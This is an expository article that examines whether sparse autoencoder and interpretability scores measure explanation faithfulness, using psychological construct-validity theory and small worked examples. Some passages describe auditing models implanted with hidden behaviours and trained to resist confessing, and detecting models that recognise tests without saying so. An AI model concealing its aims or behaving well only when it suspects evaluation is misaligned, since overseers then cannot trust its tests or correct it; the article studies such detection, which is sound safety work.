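# Do interpretability metrics measure faithfulness? Variance explained, spliced-in loss and auto-interpretation scores as measuring instruments

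## What do interpretability scores measure, and what are they used to show?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers examine the numbers that a network produces between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers represent and how they lead to the network's behaviour. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose the procedure that trains such a model, but nobody writes the algorithm that the finished model runs. This leaves a gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the interpretability gap.

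Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. A model that behaves well in tests might do so for a bad reason, and a true explanation of its internals could reveal that reason. Such explanations are hard to check because nobody has a list of right answers to compare them with. Researchers therefore grade them with numerical scores, but there is still dispute about how far a good score is evidence that an explanation is true.

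### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. In the transformer, the usual architecture, researchers most often study the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The activation at a given depth therefore includes the outputs of all earlier layers.

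A single coordinate of an activation is usually hard to interpret. The same neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. Researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the user being angry. The common assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to their definition, so activity along the direction must both predict the concept and affect what the model does. The causal condition is easy to neglect because finding a direction that predicts a concept takes far less work than showing that the model uses that direction.

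The leading explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated things is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the idea and demonstrated it in very small networks. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others.

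Suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the features exactly. If the first two are active together, each at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule picks out the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel and the activation is zero. The packing therefore works only while features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same trade-off in general terms: a nonlinear decoder can suppress small and rare interference, but it shrinks the values it recovers.

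*Toy Models of Superposition* found triangles of this kind, among other arrangements, in its small networks, but called it very unclear what to generalise to real ones. The field's most popular tool rests on the premise that superposition occurs in large language models, which is plausible, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, so observing them does little to show that superposition is present.

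### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can try to learn the set. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this by learning to copy activations through a bottleneck. It takes an activation x from one chosen place in the language model. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a bias b, and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is the sparse code z, a list that is usually much longer than x and consists mostly of zeros. Each position in the list is a latent. A decoder D then multiplies each nonzero entry by that latent's own direction and adds the results to a second bias c, which yields the reconstruction x̂. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, write down:

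z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to minimize this loss over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second term is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by λ, a weight the researcher picks, and it penalizes latent activity.

Researchers want to keep the number of nonzero entries, known as L0, low. They penalise the sum of the entries instead because training works by small steps, and a slight change in an entry almost never changes how many are nonzero. But the penalty pulls all latent values towards zero, including those of latents that should be strongly active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their TopK design keeps the k largest entries of the code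 and zeroes the others, which fixes L0 directly and leaves reconstruction error as the main quantity to minimise. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. A lower L0 leaves a person fewer latents to read at each token but normally makes the copy less accurate, and papers on new SAE designs plot L0 against the quality of the copy. L0 values between 20 and 200 are typical.

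No term in this loss rewards latents for being readable by a person or used by the language model. Training compares activations with their reconstructions and doesn't involve the model's later layers, where activations have their effects. Researchers hope that sparsity will make latents readable, and it often does, but it doesn't guarantee it. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent at a time could reconstruct perfectly by giving every activation its own latent. That SAE would have an ideal loss but capture no structure in the activations.

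Real SAEs show a milder version of the same problem, which researchers call feature absorption. If an SAE has one latent for the word "short" and another for words that begin with S, both must activate on "short" to represent both facts. The SAE can make this representation sparser by adding the "begins with S" direction to the latent for "short", so that the general latent no longer activates on that word. Anyone who treats the general latent as a detector of words beginning with S will then be wrong about some of them, and cannot tell which from the latent alone.

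Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that each latent matches something the model represents, and an evaluation should test that assumption.

### Three scores

Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction captures, and a perfect copy scores 1. Spliced-in loss is the language model's error in predicting text when reconstructed activations replace the real ones. Researchers often rescale it into loss recovered, on which the intact model scores 1 and a model with those activations removed scores 0. An auto-interpretation score measures the quality of a latent's label. A language model writes this short description from passages on which the latent fires, and the score is how accurately a model can then predict from it where else the latent fires.

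All three have a practical attraction. A researcher can compute them for any model without knowing what its true features are.

### Four uses in alignment, and what each needs to be true

**Finding a hidden objective.** An auditor wants to know whether a model has aims or habits that it does not disclose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for testing this. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained further to resist confessing. An investigating agent, itself a language model, tries to name the behaviour using various tools. The SAE tool runs the suspect model on 50 generic prompts and collects the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then keeps only the positions where those latents share a theme.

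This evidence counts only if the descriptions are true of the latents, the latents correspond to something the model represents, and that something contributes to the behaviour under investigation. For example, if a latent for government is active because the prompt mentions a government, its activity is not evidence of a secret loyalty. The filter does not rule out such cases, because a set of latents can share a theme without affecting what the model does.

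Concluding from an audit that a mechanism is absent requires the even stronger claim that the explanation leaves out nothing that matters. The case for looking inside the model is strongest here, because behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. However, SAEs and similar tools are approximations that stand in for the model, and they may lack a mechanism that the model has. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore conclude only, as Barez and colleagues put it, that "we did not find the deception mechanism in the proxy model".

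**Detecting that a model suspects a test.** Safety tests are much less useful if a model behaves well because it has recognised them. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks artificial, but the absence of such a remark is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a gap between the internal signal of this awareness and what models write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines the hard case as an internal state that reflects recognition of an evaluation but doesn't cause the model to write that it has recognised it.

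In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for such states. An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural language autoencoders*, the generated text showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and on less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

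The claim is that the model itself represents its situation as a test at that moment, so a description that merely fits the transcript is not enough to support it. Test scenarios often look like tests to any competent reader, and a describing model could produce much the same percentages by inferring this itself from traces of the input in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth, because a model's beliefs are unobservable. They checked instead that the measured awareness falls when they rewrite the inputs to be more realistic, and they conclude that NLAs can identify unspoken awareness. The check is good evidence that the measure responds to realism, but it does not show whether the model being described or the describing model recognises the test.

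**Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** Suppose a model recommends a cautious treatment, and an explanation attributes the caution to the patient's age. If the explanation is right, changing the age in the prompt should change the recommendation. Such claims are counterfactual because they concern inputs the model has not yet received. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) builds an evaluation around claims of the form "feature X drives behaviour Y", where X is some aspect of the prompt, and tests each claim by editing the prompt.

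Tools that read activations seldom produce explicit claims that X causes Y. In the same work, a language model judge searched NLA descriptions for such statements and found one for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the concept and the behaviour, but users had to guess at causation from the two appearing close together. Even an accurate list of what is present in an activation does not show which items the output depends on.

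Developers would like to remove a bad habit, or a piece of dangerous knowledge, by changing the internal states responsible for it. The explanation then has to identify something that causes the behaviour and little else. RAVEL, part of Karvonen and colleagues' suite, tests for both properties. It alters latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks whether the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

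Some latents that track a concept don't give control over it. A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour, and neither the reconstruction nor the label contains this information. Even when an edit succeeds, the account behind it can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

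### From scores to claims

Papers report scores and leave readers to infer the claims from them. This is understandable, because the true features of a language model are unknown and the field therefore relies on proxy metrics, as Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Researchers use these metrics to argue for each new SAE design, and later work builds on whichever variant scores best. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has "interpretable features" in its title, but its evaluation of the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity uses L0, variance explained and the change in the language model's loss. These are reasonable things to measure, but a feature can be unreadable, or irrelevant to the model's behaviour, and these scores may not show it.

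People who build SAEs know this. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the end goal is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the balance of sparsity and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues regard the curve that plots the two against each other as "necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs", and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes a similar view to recent work. A good curve may not even be necessary for every use, since an auditor looking for one hidden objective may need only a few accurate latents and care little about the rest of the dictionary.

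*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that improving the reconstruction of a model's activations did not necessarily improve the reconstruction of its subsequent behaviour. Inferring "this SAE would show us a hidden objective" from "this SAE explains 90% of the variance" requires an assumption about how the model works that the score does not measure.

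## What makes a score a valid measure?

Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so psychologists who want to measure them have to write a test and then justify treating the answers as evidence about a person's mind. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of the model's computation. Psychologists call their theory of such cases construct validity, and they have argued about it since the 1950s.

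### The nomological network

The easiest way to check a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outcome that people care about in its own right. An employer who gives applicants a block-handling test can check whether high scorers go on to work well, without asking what the test measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with attributes that no outcome adequately measures. They called such an attribute a construct, which a researcher postulates and expects test scores to reflect.

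In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if the aim is to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations for the correlation. The test might measure academic ambition instead. Further evidence can help decide between the two. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other groups. A test of ambition should also correlate with vocational aims, and this one barely does. That near-zero correlation supports the anxiety explanation as much as the positive results do.

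Cronbach and Meehl call the system that connects these findings a nomological network. It consists of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to observations. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. At least some of the laws must involve observations, because otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

Faithfulness has several testable consequences. If an explanation is faithful, changing the internal state it describes should change the output in the way it implies. Reading the explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. Where researchers have planted a mechanism in a model, a faithful explanation should describe that mechanism. A procedure for producing faithful explanations should find little to explain in a network that has learned nothing. A score that measures faithfulness should rise and fall with results like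 these, and a single high score does not test whether it does.

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was poor. Suppose a researcher amplifies a latent labelled "deception" and the model becomes no more deceptive. The label may be wrong, or it may be right and the theory wrong, because a model can represent a concept in a latent that has little influence on its output. The amplification may also have pushed the activations so far from their normal range that the result is uninformative. Cronbach and Meehl let the researcher choose any of these explanations but require new data to support a test or theory revised as a result. When someone wants to use the test in practice, they put the burden of proof on the test.

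The first people to use mercury thermometers could check them only against the feeling of heat, which is a bad standard. The thermometer proved more regular than the hand (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading), and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands when heated. People now trust the thermometer over the hand. An interpretability score might develop the same way, starting from researchers' impressions of which latents look sensible and becoming more reliable than those impressions. But validating the thermometer required a theory of why its reading follows the temperature. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is superposition, which is still a hypothesis for large language models.

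Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that one coefficient could express construct validity, though data can sometimes set bounds on how much of a test's variance is due to the construct. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The share due to creativity then lies between 36% and 84%.

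### Reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Every score reflects both the trait a researcher wants to measure and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to tell the two apart by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and tabulating the correlations among all the scores.

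Suppose a researcher wants to grade 200 written explanations of latents for faithfulness. She adds a second trait, clarity, meaning how well written the explanation is. A language model judge and a panel of human experts who have run experiments on the latents each rate every explanation for both traits. The judge and the panel each do all their ratings twice.

| | Faithfulness (judge) | Clarity (judge) | Faithfulness (experts) | Clarity (experts) |
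|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (judge) | (0.90) | | | |
| Clarity (judge) | 0.75 | (0.92) | | |
| Faithfulness (experts) | 0.40 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Clarity (experts) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.85) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, the correlations between the first and second round of the same ratings. All four are high, so neither the judge nor the panel is rating at random.

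The judge's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.40 on faithfulness and 0.60 on clarity. These correlations are the evidence of convergent validity, because each compares one trait across two methods. Both are clearly above zero, which is Campbell and Fiske's first requirement. Both also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method (0.30 and 0.35), as they should, although the faithfulness correlation exceeds 0.35 by only 0.05.

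The judge's faithfulness ratings correlate at 0.75 with its own clarity ratings but at only 0.40 with the experts' faithfulness ratings. This fails Campbell and Fiske's third requirement, that a measure should agree better with another method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measure of a different trait. The most likely explanation is that the judge gives credit for good writing. The experts do this too, but less, since their two ratings correlate at 0.45, just above the 0.40. A paper that reported only the 0.40 could truthfully describe it as agreement with human experts, and readers would not see the problem. This matrix cannot test the fourth requirement, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used, because that test needs at least three traits.

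Real matrices often look like this. In one that Campbell and Fiske took from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A test can also fail by agreeing too closely with a test of something else. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence whose parts agreed with each other no better than with a test of general mental alertness, so there was no reason to think it measured anything separate.

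Agreement between methods is strong evidence only to the extent that the methods are independent. Variance explained and spliced-in loss both start from the same reconstruction x̂. If they agree about which of two SAEs is better, some of that agreement comes from the shared reconstruction, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between either score and an experiment that does not use x̂.

### Reliability is not validity

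Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, based on how similar the methods being compared are. They treat agreement between two measurements of the same trait as evidence of reliability when the methods are as alike as possible, and of validity when they are as different as possible. Variance explained is highly reliable, since its values for one SAE on two large samples of similar text will nearly match. But both values come from the same formula, so if the formula measures something other than faithfulness, repeating the calculation will not expose the problem.

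Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, makes the gap explicit. It treats an observed score X as a stable part T plus random error E, and defines reliability as the stable share of the variance:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

T is the average score that a person, or an SAE, would get over many repetitions. It is usually called the "true score", but it need not reflect the construct. Longer tests reduce the error, so doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.50 raises its reliability to about 0.67, but extra data does not change what T reflects. Low reliability still limits validity, because a score cannot be expected to correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. For a reliability of 0.49, that limit is 0.70.

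### Leaving things out and letting things in

By the 1990s, textbooks listed several kinds of validity, and test developers could pick the kind that suited them. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treated them all as evidence on one question, whether the interpretations and actions people base on a score are justified. On this account, validity is a property of those interpretations and actions, not of the test. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

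Variance explained can be valid for comparing how accurately two SAEs reconstruct activations, but this doesn't support using it as evidence that either SAE would reveal a hidden objective.

Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of what it should measure. Variance explained has this problem as a measure of faithfulness because it ignores what the later layers do with the activations. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score also depends on things the test is not meant to measure. For example, needlessly difficult wording in a history exam gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves, and a question that contains a clue to its own answer gives some pupils marks they have not earned.

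Auto-interpretation scores are open to this second fault, because a more capable predicting model could raise the score while the latent and its label stay the same. Cronbach and Meehl describe a close precedent in which psychologists measured empathy by asking a judge to predict how another person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the results depended on how the judge saw people in general, so psychologists could not treat them as evidence of insight into the particular person.

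Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the claim. In Messick's example, an exam's reading load is relevant if the exam serves only to predict success in a job that requires reading. Similarly, an auditor who will always work with a particular predictor model may want the score to reflect that model's skill, while a researcher who wants to know whether the label is true does not.

### Does faithfulness have to exist?

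Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, correlations with other measures are at best a clue to validity. Ice cream sales may rise and fall with drownings because hot weather drives both, but a count of ice creams sold doesn't measure drownings. Validation research should therefore examine how the attribute affects the score.

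The dispute affects what researchers should conclude about faithfulness from the same data. Suppose that, across a hundred SAEs, those with higher variance explained also yield more faithful explanations. On the network view, this correlation is evidence that the score is valid. But if the correlation exists only because larger training budgets improve both, Borsboom and colleagues would deny that the score measures faithfulness. Their objection would matter in practice, because a developer who trained directly for variance explained could raise it without making any explanation more faithful.

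The causal view also suggests testing a score by changing whether the explanations are true while holding everything else fixed. Shuffling the text labels among an SAE's latents, for example, makes most of the labels false. Variance explained and spliced-in loss stay exactly the same because neither calculation uses the labels, so only the auto-interpretation score can fall. The first two scores can reasonably be defended as measures of the dictionary, but that defense still needs an argument that the property they measure bears on whether an explanation is true.

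Philosophers find the other condition, existence, harder to grant. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute instead of merely behaving as if it did. Interpretability researchers could in principle settle this by finding the mechanism, but Freiesleben notes that they have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.

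That objection is weaker against faithfulness, because researchers can inspect a model's weights and activations, and there is a fact about whether changing a given latent changes a given answer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) makes the bolder claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and concludes that explanatory faithfulness is well defined. Answering the objection doesn't require that claim, since even if a model had no features in the usual sense, an explanation that credited it with a deception feature would be false.

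A more serious worry for the realist is that faithfulness may not be one attribute. An explanation can be right about what activates a latent but wrong about what the latent does, or it can be true but badly incomplete. If accuracy about activation, accuracy about effects and completeness vary independently, no single number can measure all three. The causal standard still seems right for faithfulness, but researchers would have to apply it to each separately, and the network of predictions remains the practical way to collect the evidence.

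### Validity studies of AI benchmarks

AI researchers applied the theory to fairness and benchmarks before they applied it to interpretability. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that computer systems are often meant to measure unobservable constructs, and that the people who build them should test those measures for reliability and validity, as social scientists do. Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, adapted Campbell and Fiske's logic to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each purports to measure, ranked the models on every benchmark and correlated the rankings.

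Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks often failed to distinguish concepts such as reasoning and knowledge, because their rankings agreed as well across concepts as within one. Benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes agreed better than benchmarks for the same concept, as in the 0.75 cell of the invented matrix. BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure social bias, but it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model.

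Desai and colleagues note that two benchmarks may agree weakly because one of them is bad, or because their designers had different but equally sensible ideas of the concept. There was no validated benchmark they could use to decide between these explanations. Interpretability has both problems, since researchers use "faithful" in several senses and have not established any score as a reference.

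Strong agreement between scores can also mislead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical models that infer a few hidden capabilities from many benchmark scores, and found that the main "capability" they extract is largely a proxy for the language model's size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with room for measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws. The same problem can arise in comparisons between SAEs, because dictionary size, sparsity and length of training could move several scores together whether or not the explanations become truer.

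Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### The Mechanistic Validity framework

Mechanistic Validity, a website of 2026 that names no authors, applies the theory to interpretability itself. Its main target is claims about circuits, the sets of components that researchers credit with a particular computation. It has no overall score. Under Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types*, a claim has to answer five questions:

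- Construct validity: is the thing claimed a coherent concept?
- Measurement validity: is the instrument behind the evidence trustworthy?
- Internal validity: does the evidence establish that the component carries out the computation?
- External validity: does the claim hold beyond the conditions of the experiment?
- Interpretive validity: does the evidence support the story that researchers tell about the mechanism?

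The order matters, with construct validity first and interpretive validity last. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* adds that researchers must define the construct independently of the components their procedure finds. Otherwise the procedure cannot fail, because whatever it finds becomes the definition.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features rates them weak on all five. Its most persuasive reason is that researchers often use the same passages to label a latent and to show that the label fits, which is circular. Another reason is that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries. Two SAEs may explain almost the same amount of variance but imply different sets of features in the model, so a reliable score can accompany an unreliable explanation. Amplifying a latent sometimes changes the output as its label implies, but experimenters often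 amplify it to five to ten times its normal activation, and the results are poor evidence of what it does at its usual strength. The page also sets up a multitrait-multimethod matrix for SAE features but can fill in only one comparison, between SAEs with different seeds.

This verdict deserves some caution because the page mostly states its evidence without citing studies, and it exaggerates at least one gap by calling selectivity untested. RAVEL tests selectivity by changing the country a model associates with Paris to Japan and checking that the language stays French. The framework's grades are also inconsistent. One page reports that no published paper has reached the top grade, "Validated", but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* lists work on how a small network learned modular addition as "Validated (within scope)". The five questions are useful even to someone who distrusts the grades.

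The most important point in the case study is that, with an SAE, "the instrument creates the object". Training an SAE produces the latents that are then scored, and they could score well even if they divide up the activations in a way the model never uses. The framework contrasts SAEs with probes, small classifiers that look for a concept chosen in advance. This contrast is one of degree, because a probe can also score well through its own capacity to fit data, as Mechanistic Validity acknowledges elsewhere. But a probe starts from a named concept that the model may not represent, while an SAE supplies both the list of features and the evidence for them. To check whether the list is right, researchers need something the SAE did not produce, such as a mechanism they planted themselves or an experiment on the model's behaviour.

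### Questions for the three scores

For each kind of validity, the table lists a question about variance explained, spliced-in loss and auto-interpretation scores. It includes reliability because a measure must be reliable to be valid. The row on internal validity uses the causal test from Borsboom and colleagues.

| Kind of validity | Question to put to the score | Result that would count against it |
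|---|---|---|
| Construct: definition | Can researchers define a faithful explanation without mentioning the SAE or the score? | The only definition on offer is a high score |
| Construct: coverage | Which parts of faithfulness does the score leave out? | An explanation scores near the maximum but omits something the behaviour depends on |
| Measurement: reliability | Does the score stay the same with new text, a new seed or another judge model? | The ranking of two SAE designs flips when only the seed changes |
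| Convergent | Does the score agree with measures of faithfulness that work in a different way? | It agrees only with scores that use the same reconstruction |
| Discriminant | Does the score hold steady when only something other than faithfulness changes? | It rises with a more capable predictor, or is just as high for a network with random weights |
| Internal | If someone swaps a true explanation for a false one and changes nothing else, does the score fall? | The score does not move |
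| Criterion | Do auditors with higher-scoring explanations find more hidden objectives? | They do no better than auditors with lower-scoring ones |
| External | Does the link between the score and faithfulness hold for other models, layers and kinds of text? | The link appears only in the setting where researchers first found it |
| Interpretive | Does the conclusion go further than what the score tests? | A paper reports variance explained and concludes that the model uses the latents |

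## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

Interpretability researchers use "faithful" for at least four properties. An explanation may give the same outputs as the model, preserve the information in an activation, assign the correct causal role to a named part of the model, or describe the steps the model computes. A score that tracks one of these properties can track the others poorly, even in a network with only two hidden units.

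### Four properties in one small network

The network takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and computes whether they differ. This function is XOR, short for "exclusive or".

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

An output above 0.5 means "different". The unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ is active only when both are on, and the output layer uses h₂ to cancel the count.

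Now suppose a researcher who has seen only the outputs proposes another account, in which h₁ detects a without b, h₂ detects b without a, and the network signals a difference when either detector is active. The table compares the real values with those the detector account implies.

| a | b | Real h₁ | Real h₂ | Real output | Claimed h₁ | Claimed h₂ | Claimed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
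| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector account matches the model's output on every input, so it has perfect output agreement. Much of the literature on circuits uses "faithfulness" to mean this kind of agreement. For example, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines it as the extent to which a circuit captures the full model's performance on a task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call output agreement behavioural faithfulness, and reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for explanations whose steps match the model's internal mechanism. The detector account lacks explanatory faithfulness because it is wrong about the hidden units on two of the four inputs.

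Preserving the information in a network's activations is also different from explaining how the network uses it. The pair (h₁, h₂) only takes the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A dictionary with one latent for "exactly one input is on" and another for "both are on" reconstructs these values perfectly, so its variance explained is 1. If the output layer were changed to h₁ − h₂, the network would compute whether at least one input is on, but neither the dictionary nor its score would change.

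A claim about causal role concerns one part at a time. An example is "When both inputs are on, h₂ suppresses the answer." We can verify this by setting h₂ to zero on the input (1, 1), which raises the output from 0 to 2. This test doesn't require knowing what h₁ does, so we can verify the claim without knowing the mechanism.

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation is faithful over a set of data to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the model's. This definition is too weak by itself. Suppose the network had a third hidden unit that always equalled h₁ but had no effect on the output. An explanation that attributed h₁'s effect on the output to the third unit would match every activation on every input, and only an intervention, such as setting that unit to zero, would reveal the mistake.

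### Faithfulness and plausibility

All four properties differ from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge will rely on it.

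Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness because people who understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. Their argument seems too strict for experts who can run experiments on the model or who planted the mechanism themselves, since they have other evidence. But it does apply to anyone, human or language model, who grades an explanation only by reading it.

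They also reject testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people with a task. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text that a model has classified. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. So if auditors find more hidden objectives with an explanation, that is good evidence that the explanation is useful but weaker evidence that it is faithful.

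Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rested on three assumptions that researchers seldom stated. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. XOR is a counterexample, because a network with hidden units ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) would work as the detector account claims, yet give the same answers as a network that doesn't. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that different parts of the input contribute independently to the decision, which is also false of XOR, since the effect of a depends on b.

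### Degrees of faithfulness

Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can usually find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg thought collecting such counterexamples had become unproductive. They asked instead for graded measures that would show when an explanation is faithful enough to use, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

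*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a measure of this kind. It treats the network and the explanation as two causal models, one detailed and one simple, and matches each variable in the explanation to a group of units in the network. In the basic experiment, called an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the values of some units with the values they take on a second input, and makes the corresponding swap in the explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded faithfulness metric.

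When the XOR network runs on (1, 0) with h₁ copied in from (0, 1), it still answers "different", because h₁ is 1 on both inputs. The detector account predicts "same", because the first detector falls to 0 and the second stays at 0. There are 32 such swaps (two units, four inputs to run and four to copy from), and the detector account predicts the network's answer in 20 of them, an accuracy of 62.5%. The explanation "at least one input is on, but not both" predicts all 32. It ignores whether h₁ is 1 or 2, but causal abstraction allows an explanation to merge states of the network if its predictions still hold after the swaps. Copying values only from the input that the network is already running changes nothing, so the measure then reduces to output agreement.

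The general form of the measure is

S over I ~ P of Sim( τ(M after I), M* after ω(I) )

M is the network and M* is the explanation. I is an intervention drawn from a distribution P. The map τ translates the network's state into the explanation's terms, and ω translates the intervention. Sim compares the two results, and S summarises the comparisons in one number.

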